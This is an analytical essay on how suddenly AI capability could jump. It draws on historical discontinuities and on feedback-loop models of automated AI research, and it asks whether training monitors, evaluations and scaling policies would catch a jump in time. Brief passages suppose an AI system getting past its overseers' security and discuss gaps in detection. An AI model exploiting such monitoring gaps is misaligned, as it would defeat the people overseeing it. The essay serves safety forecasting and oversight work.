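Grace (2015) lists several reasons AI might advance more abruptly than ships and bridges did. Software seems unusually open to sudden insights, a new algorithm needs no new factories, the ingredients of intelligence may be simple, and AI might speed up its own development. None of the ten historical events had that last feature. The study of those events is useful mainly as evidence against the view that technology never jumps, and it provides little evidence about how often AI will.

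### Were the changes small, and what came next?

Most of the ten events took enormous effort. A transatlantic cable, a record-breaking bridge and a pyramid were large projects rather than small design changes, and their builders knew what they were building. New Yorkers celebrated the first transatlantic telegraph cable with a parade.

Superconductors are the closest example here of a small change causing a sudden jump. They carry electricity with no resistance, but only when very cold, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule them out above about 30 kelvin, or −243°C. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen that became superconducting at about that temperature. The next year, another team replaced the lanthanum with yttrium, adjusted the proportions and made a superconductor that worked above 90 kelvin. The theory hadn't predicted this, but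 the team was testing for superconductivity and saw it immediately.

After the yttrium compound, the record temperature also rose faster, by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, although in these trends that progress took years or decades.

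Jumps are also not always followed by further progress. Nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years, and apparently nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years. Brunel, its engineer, had built it for a trade with the Far East that never had enough passengers.

### The first nuclear reactor: a threshold that physicists saw coming

Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started the first self-sustaining man-made nuclear reaction on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. Their reactor was a large stack of graphite blocks with uranium inside. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, and the rest escape or get absorbed.

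The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A group of neutrons that starts with N₀ members has, after n generations,

N = N₀ × kⁿ

After a thousand generations, fewer than one in 20,000 neutrons remain if k is 0.99, but there are about 21,000 times as many as at the start if k is 1.01. A 2 per cent difference in k therefore decides whether the reaction dies out or grows rapidly, and a thousand generations in a graphite reactor take only about a second.

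This is probably the clearest physical example of a small change with an enormous effect. In 1941, results from a stack at Columbia University implied a k of only 0.87, even for a stack of unlimited size. Purer materials and a better arrangement then raised k gradually, but the reaction did not sustain itself until k reached 1. On the day it did, the last step was to pull a neutron-absorbing rod out about another foot.

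Fermi's team raised k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, to about 1.0006. The reaction then doubled about every two minutes. It would have doubled about every 1.2 seconds if every neutron had appeared at the moment of fission, but about 0.65 per cent come from the fragments of split nuclei, which release them seconds or even a minute later. The immediate neutrons alone were slightly too few to sustain the reaction, so its growth depended on the delayed ones. This slowed it enough for the operators to watch their instruments and push the rods back in.

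That protection lasts only while k stays below about 1.0065. Above that, the immediate neutrons can sustain growth without the delayed ones. At a k of 1.02, the reaction would have doubled roughly 20 times a second, too fast for anyone to insert a control rod in time. So there were two thresholds close together, one where growth began and one where it became too fast for people to stop.

The physicists were not surprised by either. Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, and a stack with k below 1 multiplies them by a factor that approaches

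1 ÷ (1 − k)

The factor is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. So the count climbs steeply before the threshold, and its reciprocal (one divided by the count) falls towards zero. The team plotted the reciprocal as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and used the plot to predict which layer would reach the threshold. They kept the control rods in until they were ready, then withdrew the last one in stages and compared each reading with Fermi's calculation.

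Yudkowsky rightly points out that a nearly critical pile existed only an hour before the critical one, but an hour was enough warning for Fermi's team. They knew the pile would become critical when its neutron multiplication factor reached exactly 1, and they knew which measurement would show them approaching that threshold. AI developers can track a model's loss to several decimal places, but they have no theory that predicts the loss at which a model could begin to improve itself without help.

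The jump of about 7,000 years in the table is the atomic bomb, not the reactor. The bomb also depended on a threshold, but Grace points out that it drew on a newly discovered source of energy and that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. One commenter on the forum post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the bomb's suddenness owed a lot to the difficulty of producing enough uranium and plutonium, and that people wrongly attribute it entirely to the physics of a critical mass. Another disagrees. Either way, the jump was in energy per kilogram, and it isn't clear that the bomb was a cheaper way to blow things up.

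### The Wright brothers: years of disbelief

Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first controlled, powered aeroplane flights on 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina. The longest of the four that day lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. By October 1905, Wilbur could circle a field near Dayton, Ohio, for more than half an hour and cover 24 miles.

Hardly anyone noticed. One of the earliest eyewitness accounts of the Dayton flights appeared in January 1905 in a beekeeping magazine whose editor had gone to watch. A year later, *Scientific American* was still openly sceptical and wondered why American reporters had missed such a sensational story. General doubt lasted until August 1908, when Wilbur Wright flew before crowds near Le Mans in France, more than four and a half years after the first flight.

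The Wright brothers were partly responsible for the delay. They wanted to protect their design until they had a patent and a buyer, and they didn't fly at all between October 1905 and May 1908. But anyone could have gone to Dayton and asked the neighbours what they had seen. Many people had heard false claims of flight before and assumed this one was false too. They had heard about the new capability but didn't believe it existed, so for the purpose of measuring detection lag, they hadn't yet noticed it.

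The aeroplane's weak performance made it easier to ignore. According to Grace, the 1903 machine had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the best ocean liners would average by 1909. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 show only one jump of more than ten years of progress, when a British jet gained 19 years in 1956. By this measure the first aeroplane was not a jump, even though it was a new kind of machine.

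In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the Atlantic non-stop in about 16 hours, some four times as fast as the best liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The record then reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement all at once. Grace thinks anyone watching the right trends could have predicted a similar jump with the intercontinental missile, because a rocket must travel at thousands of miles an hour to reach another continent.

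The Wright brothers are a limited example of an unnoticed takeoff, because they knew what they had on the first morning and only outsiders missed it. Airplanes took another decade and a half to cross an ocean, so outsiders had time to correct their mistake. If an AI takeoff lasted a few days, outsiders this slow would learn of it long after it had ended, and any timely response would depend on the people inside.

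### Chess engines: steady progress and a quick defeat

In an essay, Andy Jones of the AI company Anthropic used computer chess to show how steady progress can produce a sudden change. He wrote that chess programs had improved by 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. In 2000, a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90 per cent.

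Elo ratings measure a player's strength from results against other players. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

Jones's figure of 50 points a year is about right. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against one another, and the top rating on its list rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3573 in 2020, or 54 points a year. But the decade he gives for a program to go from an expected score of 10 per cent to 90 per cent is too short. The program has to go from 382 points behind its opponent to 382 points ahead, a gain of 764, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year.

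His starting date also looks too late. The best program on the Swedish list in 2000 was rated 2607. A grandmaster would have needed a rating of about 2989 to expect to score 90 per cent against it, and no human has ever passed 2882. A typical strong grandmaster, rated 2600, could have expected to score about 90 per cent against the best program in 1993 and about 10 per cent by 2008. These comparisons are rough because the Swedish ratings came mainly from games between programs, but the essay's general point still holds.

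The change took 15 years, which is sudden only relative to a much longer history. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level, in 1957, to superhuman. It dates the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and the top human, Garry Kasparov, had a rating of 2851. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, but its six games were too few to prove which player was stronger.

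Someone who watched only the results of games would have noticed little change for decades. If computers gain 50 rating points a year, a grandmaster's expected score against them takes 15 years to fall from nearly 100 per cent to 90 per cent. Over the next 15 years, it falls to 68 per cent by year five, 34 per cent by year ten and 11 per cent by year fifteen. This could shock individual players. David Levy, a Scottish master who had won a bet that no computer would beat him by 1978, defeated the world computer champion 4–0 in 1984. In December 1989, he lost 4–0 to a program called Deep Thought.

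The ratings gave much better warning. If someone in 1995 had extended the Swedish list's average rise since 1984, they would have expected a program to reach 2851 in about 2004, only two years before one did. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in the list from 1984 to 2018. The largest came in 2008, when a strong new program appeared and the association also switched to faster computers. It equaled four years of progress, and some of it came from the faster computers.

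Overseers of AI may care about outcomes that resemble match results, such as whether a system can get past their security. A steadily improving system could go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding within a few years, or much sooner if it improved faster. Chess players could foresee this change in chess programs because everyone agreed on a single rating scale and thousands of games had fixed each program's place on it.

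### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of runaway trading

In 2012, Knight Capital, a New Jersey stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. At 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, one of its computer systems began e-mailing staff about an error. The system had sent 97 of these messages by the time the market opened at 9.30, and nobody had acted on them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, traced the cause in SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The fault had built up over nine years:

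1. Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough shares. They did not retest the function.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a stock-exchange programme and reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

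When trading opened, the switch turned on Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

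The 97 e-mails named the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled", so an engineer who read them might have found the fault almost an hour and a half before the market opened. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the open, senior employees saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring program they used gave no automatic warnings, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The limit wasn't connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders.

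The staff then tried to diagnose the problem while the system kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on Power Peg on those servers too and made the losses worse. Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the trading without anyone having to understand the cause, but Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

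Knight's software malfunctioned but did not gain any ability. It followed an old instruction very quickly, and it could not improve itself or hide what it was doing. A jump in capability would be harder to catch in one respect, because a sudden improvement might look like good news, whereas Knight's staff could see at once that something had gone wrong. But the case is still strong evidence about response lag, because trained people with money at stake needed about 45 minutes from the opening of the market to stop a system they owned and were watching.

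### Which of the three claims does each case support?

| Case | A small change caused a large jump | Fast growth followed | Overseers missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | Yes, on one measure | Faster progress, but over years | No |
| Chicago reactor | Yes, at a known threshold | Yes, though delayed neutrons slowed it to minutes | No, they predicted it |
| Wright brothers | No, not in speed | No | Outsiders did, for years |
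| Chess engines | No | No, the gains were steady | No, the ratings were public |
| Knight Capital | No, it caused damage and no new ability | No, though the losses mounted within minutes | They missed the early warnings and then responded too slowly |

The reactor supports the first two claims and Knight Capital the third, but none of these cases supports all three.

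## How fast could capability grow after the jump?

In most published models, takeoff lasts months to years, and its speed comes from AI doing more and more of the research that improves AI. A takeoff lasting days would also need either a first round of improvement that takes about a day or a system that is very easy to improve, as Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to be. Forecasters had to guess many of the numbers in these models.

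### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom writes the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

One formula for the rate of growth is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard each further step is. If a project doubles its effort while each step becomes twice as hard, capability grows at the same speed as before. Nobody has a unit for either quantity, so the formula can't produce a forecast by itself, but it shows that growth can be fast either because optimisation power is high or because recalcitrance is low.

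Capability could grow fast after the jump in more than one way. One way is through low recalcitrance, meaning that further improvement takes little effort. In Byrnes's account of a brain-like AI, so little work remains that capability can grow fast without any increase in the effort put into it.

The other is a rapid rise in optimisation power. Once an AI can do research, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point where the system itself supplies most of the effort. If its effort is then proportional to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance instead falls as the system improves, each doubling is quicker than the last, and if it rises, slower.

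A small design change can speed up capability growth by lowering recalcitrance, as when a training rule opens up a set of easy improvements. It can also raise optimisation power, as when a better memory makes the system a more useful engineer.

### When AI does all the research

In a software feedback loop, AI improves AI software, which makes AI better at research, without new chips. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends mainly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Efficiency has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much.

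Suppose that AI has taken over all the research and that its output rises in proportion to the efficiency of its software. The time between doublings then changes as follows:

1. To double software efficiency once, the total research ever done has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling needs the same factor again, but starts from a total that is already 2^(1/r) times as large. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research.
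3. The AI now works twice as fast, which halves the time that research takes.

Putting these together gives

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, the ratio is about 0.71, so each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the one before. If r is 0.7, the ratio is about 1.35 and growth slows. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time. The table shows the time needed to reach a given gain when the first doubling takes six months.

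| Gain in software efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 8 times | 13 months | 18 months | 25 months |
| 32 times | 17 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1,024 times | 20 months | 5 years | 27 years |

If r is 2, an endless series of doublings would take about 20.5 months. Efficiency can't become infinite, so some physical limit would have to stop the doublings before then.

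This run-up is a problem for the idea of an unnoticed takeoff. Growth in the r = 2 column eventually becomes fast enough to meet Bostrom's definition, but the last three and a half days begin only after 15 doublings, when the software is already more than 30,000 times as efficient as at the start. By then the developer has had 20 months of increasingly strange results. If physical limits stop the process earlier, it never reaches those last days.

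A quicker first doubling shortens the whole schedule. With r still at 2, the run-up takes 24 days if the first doubling takes a week, and about three and a half days if the first doubling takes a day. So a fast takeoff through this loop needs both a high r and something that cuts the first doubling from months to about a day.

### A one-off gain or a better return on research

A small change could affect this schedule by raising the level of the software once, or by raising r.

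Suppose a change makes the software eight times as efficient overnight, a gain of three doublings. The simplest assumption is that researchers would have found the same gain later, so further improvements are as hard to find as if the software had reached that level gradually. If r is 2, the change saves 13 months and the next doubling takes about two months. If r is 0.7, it saves 25 months, but the next doubling takes 15. The jump moves progress ahead on the same schedule, so if progress was slowing before the jump, it keeps slowing afterwards.

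A more generous assumption is that the change comes from a new line of research and leaves all the old ideas to be found. The AI then works eight times as fast on problems that are no harder than before. With r at 0.7, the next doubling takes about three weeks instead of six months. Each later doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and after seven of them, or about 15 months, the pace is back to one doubling in six months. By then the software has become 128 times as efficient, on top of the original eightfold gain. A one-off change could therefore set off a very large burst of progress even when r is too low for runaway growth.

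Raising r has a much smaller effect at first. If a change moves r from 0.9 to 1.1, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the one before, instead of 1.08 times. Growth that would have slowed now speeds up, much as a chain reaction does when its multiplication factor passes 1. But if the first doubling takes six months in both cases, a 32-fold gain takes 27 months instead of 35, and the two cases would be hard to tell apart after one or two doublings.

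The value of r depends on how quickly good ideas run out and how much each new one is worth. No setting in a training program controls it, but a design change might raise it by making AI better at choosing which experiments to run. An improvement whose benefit grows with compute wouldn't raise r much if the developer's chips stayed the same.

### Davidson: automation that builds up over years

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model splits research on AI software and chips into many tasks. AI takes over these tasks progressively, rather than all at once, as effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) rises. Automating tasks speeds up research, which makes the software more efficient. This raises effective compute again, so AI can automate more tasks.

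The length of the takeoff depends heavily on how much more effective compute it takes to automate all cognitive tasks than to automate 20 per cent of them. Davidson estimates that going from 20 per cent to full automation would take about three years, but this is very uncertain, and *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives his 80 per cent range as 0.8 to 12.5 years. In his model, a small design change counts as extra effective compute. If full automation took 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation, a change equivalent to 10 times more compute would cover a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

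AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model put human-level AI in 2040 with its original settings, but puts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures for compute and software progress. Davidson never claimed that the model describes the period after full automation well, and that period matters most for a fast takeoff.

### Forethought: how suddenly would AI take over?

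Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) examines the handover from human researchers to AI. It compares the software loop with two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI builds more of them. All three loops have delays, since a new leading model takes about three months to train, a new chip design takes many months to reach production, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Automation would also come piece by piece, because some tasks are harder to learn than others.

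Software should therefore speed up first and most abruptly. A leading laboratory had only a few hundred people working on software research, by Forethought's count, and automation could replace them with the equivalent of millions. Estimates of the initial speed-up range from 2 to 20 times, though Forethought calls these estimates very speculative. Even at the top of that range, a year's progress would take about 18 days.

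In a 2025 Forethought study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the size of the burst that could follow. They based r mainly on how much more efficiently AI systems had come to reach the same performance, then raised it because better software also makes new levels of performance possible. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that the software loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. Even ten years of progress in one year would leave overseers months to notice.

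### AI Futures Project: does research taste improve fast enough?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has the most detailed model. It starts with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. Coding ability then matters less and less, because the company has too few chips to run all the experiments its AI could program. Progress depends more on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them.

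The group asks whether better taste alone could keep speeding up research once people are no longer needed. AI with better taste gets more from each experiment, but the next improvement is harder to find. In the group's median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17 per cent the time falls at least as sharply as in the r = 2 example. A small change that improved an AI's taste could move a company from doublings that slow down to doublings that speed up.

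With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the 2025 model gave a 26 per cent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 per cent chance in under three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. The group says it based only some of the model's settings on data and guessed the rest.

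In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added the leading model's training run to its simulation, which had previously assumed that improved software took effect at once. With this change, simulated takeoffs were somewhat slower, and very fast ones were less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, suspects that real research has more steps that must happen in order than any tidy model includes, so he sets a minimum length of six months for a quarter of his simulated takeoffs. All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows.

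The August update also changed how the group forecasts the arrival of the automated coder. The earlier version relied on time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had criticised this approach. The AI Futures model has 33 adjustable settings, compared with 8 in METR's. Changing just one, which controls whether longer tasks get easier to master, could move the forecast from 2028 to 2049.

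The group now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads it, estimates that they currently work at 2 times normal speed. He thinks the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to about 20 times normal speed. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and points to spring 2028. Forecasts based on revenue and on time horizons gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the settings for all three forecasts, and they admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

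### Experiments need chips

The derivation above treated AI labour as the only input to research. In practice researchers test their ideas by training networks, and better software doesn't add any chips. Suppose that labour contributes a share a of research and a fixed stock of chips contributes the rest. Doubling the efficiency of the AI's software then multiplies research output by 2^a, and the ratio between one doubling and the next becomes

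2^(1/r − a)

If r is 2 and a is one half, the ratio is exactly 1, and the runaway growth in the table becomes a steady doubling every six months.

Chips probably account for more than half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. It also cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, a would be around one third, and r would have to be above 3 for doublings to speed up.

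This formula still assumes that plenty of labour can partly make up for scarce chips. If it can't, a million AI researchers waiting for the same data centre would achieve little more than a thousand would. Two economists tried to measure how far labour and compute can replace each other by looking at how laboratories responded to changes in pay and compute prices, but their results were inconclusive. Today's research methods suit laboratories where skilled people are scarce, and Lifland reasonably points out that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments.

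Cunningham and colleagues raise a related problem with improvements that work only at large scale. In the extreme case, AI researchers could find much better algorithms but get almost nothing from them until the company had bought more chips. That would tie the pace of the software loop to how fast factories can make chips.

### Training takes time

In the r = 2 example, the fourth doubling takes about two months, which is shorter than a single training run for a leading model. From then on, software ideas would arrive faster than the company could build them into new models. The company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, but the new model would then be less capable than one from a full run.

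Better tools and post-training avoid most of this delay, so they are the most likely route to growth within days, but they also have less room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run a network's calculations on a chip. If these programs already use half of the chip's capacity, further work can at most double their speed. Growth from such changes alone would probably stop after a few doublings, until the company trained a new model.

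### The slowest step sets the pace

If AI makes most of a job much faster, the remaining part soon takes up nearly all the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If AI does 90 per cent of research a hundred times as fast and the other 10 per cent continues at its current speed, research as a whole goes about nine times as fast. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise that only to ten times.

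The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become Anthropic's bottleneck as its AI model, Claude, writes more of the code. A company could let AI do the checking too, but that would remove both a source of delay and one of the few moments when a person looks at what the AI has produced.

Parts of the software that AI improves slowly can also limit growth. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts that one's compute use by a factor of a hundred, the total falls by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which the conditions for acceleration hold until the unimproved part accounts for most of the compute. During the spurt, an observer could easily mistake it for the start of a runaway process.

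Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* goes further and argues that such friction will add up, with more work duplicated or lost as a company puts more agents and compute into a problem. The essay still predicts huge and disruptive changes from AI, but at a pace closer to linear than exponential. This seems plausible for any one method of working, but it is weaker as a long-term forecast because AI researchers could also work on cutting waste.

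Progress can still be fast even if these obstacles prevent a runaway loop. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a calculation from the AI Alignment Forum with r at 0.7, well below the runaway threshold. In that calculation, fully automating research still produced 3.5 years of progress in the first year, without any extra chips, because it added so much labour at the start. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly distinguishes effort from calendar time. Each improvement may take more work than the one before, but improvements can still come faster if the work done per month grows even more.

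### How much AI research does AI do already?

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first figures from its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. This is the second-highest level on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude hadn't reached full autonomy in any kind of work Anthropic measured.

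For more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude was either leading or doing large parts under close direction. Anthropic drew these figures from its internal records, including staff messages. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents, programs that work largely on their own, were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

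The index is a prototype from a company describing its own product, and it measures who does the work rather than how fast the work goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only about 35 per cent faster, by Amdahl's law. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since people still have to supervise and check. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report on that model's tests, found no sustained twofold acceleration in the company's AI progress. This is consistent with the index, because AI can take on a quarter of the work in six months without doubling the pace of research.

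In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said that AI was already speeding up the company's work, but that an AI able to design and develop its own successor did not yet exist. For a takeoff, though, the trend matters more than the current level. If the share Claude leads rose from 26 to 90 per cent as quickly as it rose from 1 to 26, the handover from people to AI would be nearly complete in early 2027. The index doesn't show that this will happen. The first 26 per cent probably included the easiest tasks to hand over, and the last 10 per cent could take longer than everything before it.

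### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to estimate how close the software loop is to sustaining its own acceleration. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Full automation wouldn't guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good predicted, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Their test multiplies three numbers:

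strength of the loop = return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better software on AI

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first number, r in the earlier derivation, at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been growing roughly threefold a year.

The paper measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score, which makes the third number 6.5 in the paper's units. With those two numbers fixed, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

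Their estimate for recent AI is 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

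At 9 per cent a point, the strength of the feedback loop is about 0.56. If companies stopped adding people and chips, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 35 per cent longer than the one before, which is close to the r = 0.7 column in the table. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't yet speed up its own development enough for progress to accelerate without outside help, although the effect seems to be growing.

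The result is sensitive to its inputs. The economists consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, since it comes from people's impressions of their own work, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent a point. But they also list another researcher's estimate that software efficiency, counting every stage of training, improves tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

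In this model, a change that made software ten times as efficient would add about 15 points to the index, or a year of progress at the rate the AI Futures Project now assumes. If each point raises research productivity by 9 per cent, the change would also make research about 3.6 times as productive. That would strongly boost further progress at first, but with the feedback loop below 1, the boost would fade.

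The acceleration would last only if a change raised one of the three numbers themselves. The most likely candidate is the effect of better AI on research effort, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence. A modest change could raise it suddenly by letting AI take over a step people still do, such as deciding which results to believe, if that step had been holding up everything else.

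## Would tests and trend lines reveal the jump in time?

Tests could reveal a large jump within days if the developer was already checking for the right ability while the model trained. Public trend lines might show within a few months that progress had doubled in speed, but they would show almost nothing of a takeoff that lasted days.

The engineers who train a model have the first chance to notice a new ability, followed by the staff who test the model for dangers, then any outside evaluators, and finally the analysts who plot published scores. People at every stage can miss it.

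### During training

Engineers follow a training run mainly through its loss, an average over a huge number of predictions, and ordinary fluctuations in the loss can hide a phase change. In the earlier example of malicious code, the new ability lowered the loss by only 0.0003. If the loss varies by about 0.01 from one batch of text to the next, an engineer would have to average over more than 1,000 batches before the drop stood out even slightly, and ordinary learning would lower the loss over those batches anyway.

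Loss is better at showing a general improvement. *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time and proposed using this as a pacing measure for AI development. Perplexity is loss on another scale, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. A design change that helped a model predict nearly everything would lower it noticeably, but a change to post-training or to the surrounding tools would not, because those come after pretraining.

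Testing each checkpoint for specific abilities fills some of this gap. Suppose engineers save a checkpoint every day and give it 100 questions on writing malicious code. If the score rises from 5 to 30 per cent between two checkpoints, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the test takes six hours, the engineers learn of the ability at most 30 hours after it appears. If they test only the finished model, they may learn of it weeks later. DeepSeek's engineers saw R1-Zero's sudden gain because they were already tracking its score in a mathematics competition.

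These tests would miss a slow start, because a rise from 5 to 8 per cent on the same 100 questions could easily be luck. Developers also won't write tests for abilities they haven't thought of. Adding more tests produces more false alarms. A developer that runs 50 tests on every checkpoint, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, will get about two or three false alarms per checkpoint and may learn to ignore them. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it may fail a test of something it could do after a little more training.

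Engineers could in principle look inside the network instead of testing its behaviour. But Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how the models do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

AI agents now do some of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update on how much the company's coding agents contribute to its research, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Agents can read every chart at any hour, which should shorten the detection lag. But they failed at about a fifth of these tasks, so a developer that relied on them would need another way to catch what they missed.

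### What makes a developer test again?

A full safety evaluation takes too long to repeat after every change to a model, so developers need a rule for when to run one. Their early rules were based on effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its 2023 rules for handling dangerous capabilities, required the company to test again after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's 2023 rules set the interval at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 rules set it at sixfold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month interval to catch improvements made after pretraining.

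In principle, these rules covered a design change that used no extra chips, because effective compute counts efficiency gains. At their usual rate, efficiency gains alone would take about 8, 16 and 21 months to reach the twofold, fourfold and sixfold thresholds. A jump below the relevant threshold would not have triggered a test by itself.

The rules also depended on the developer knowing how much efficiency it had gained. A scale-dependent improvement can look worthless in a small trial, so a team might record a gain of 1.2 when the gain in the full-size run was 5. Changing the tools around a model adds no training compute, so the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games would not have changed any of these measures.

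Later versions of the rules rely less on compute and more on judgement. Under its policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and adds a discussion when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers any new or updated system with a plausible chance of crossing a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address, and mentions small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, relies on regular tests with an alert level set below the dangerous level, so that the warning comes early.

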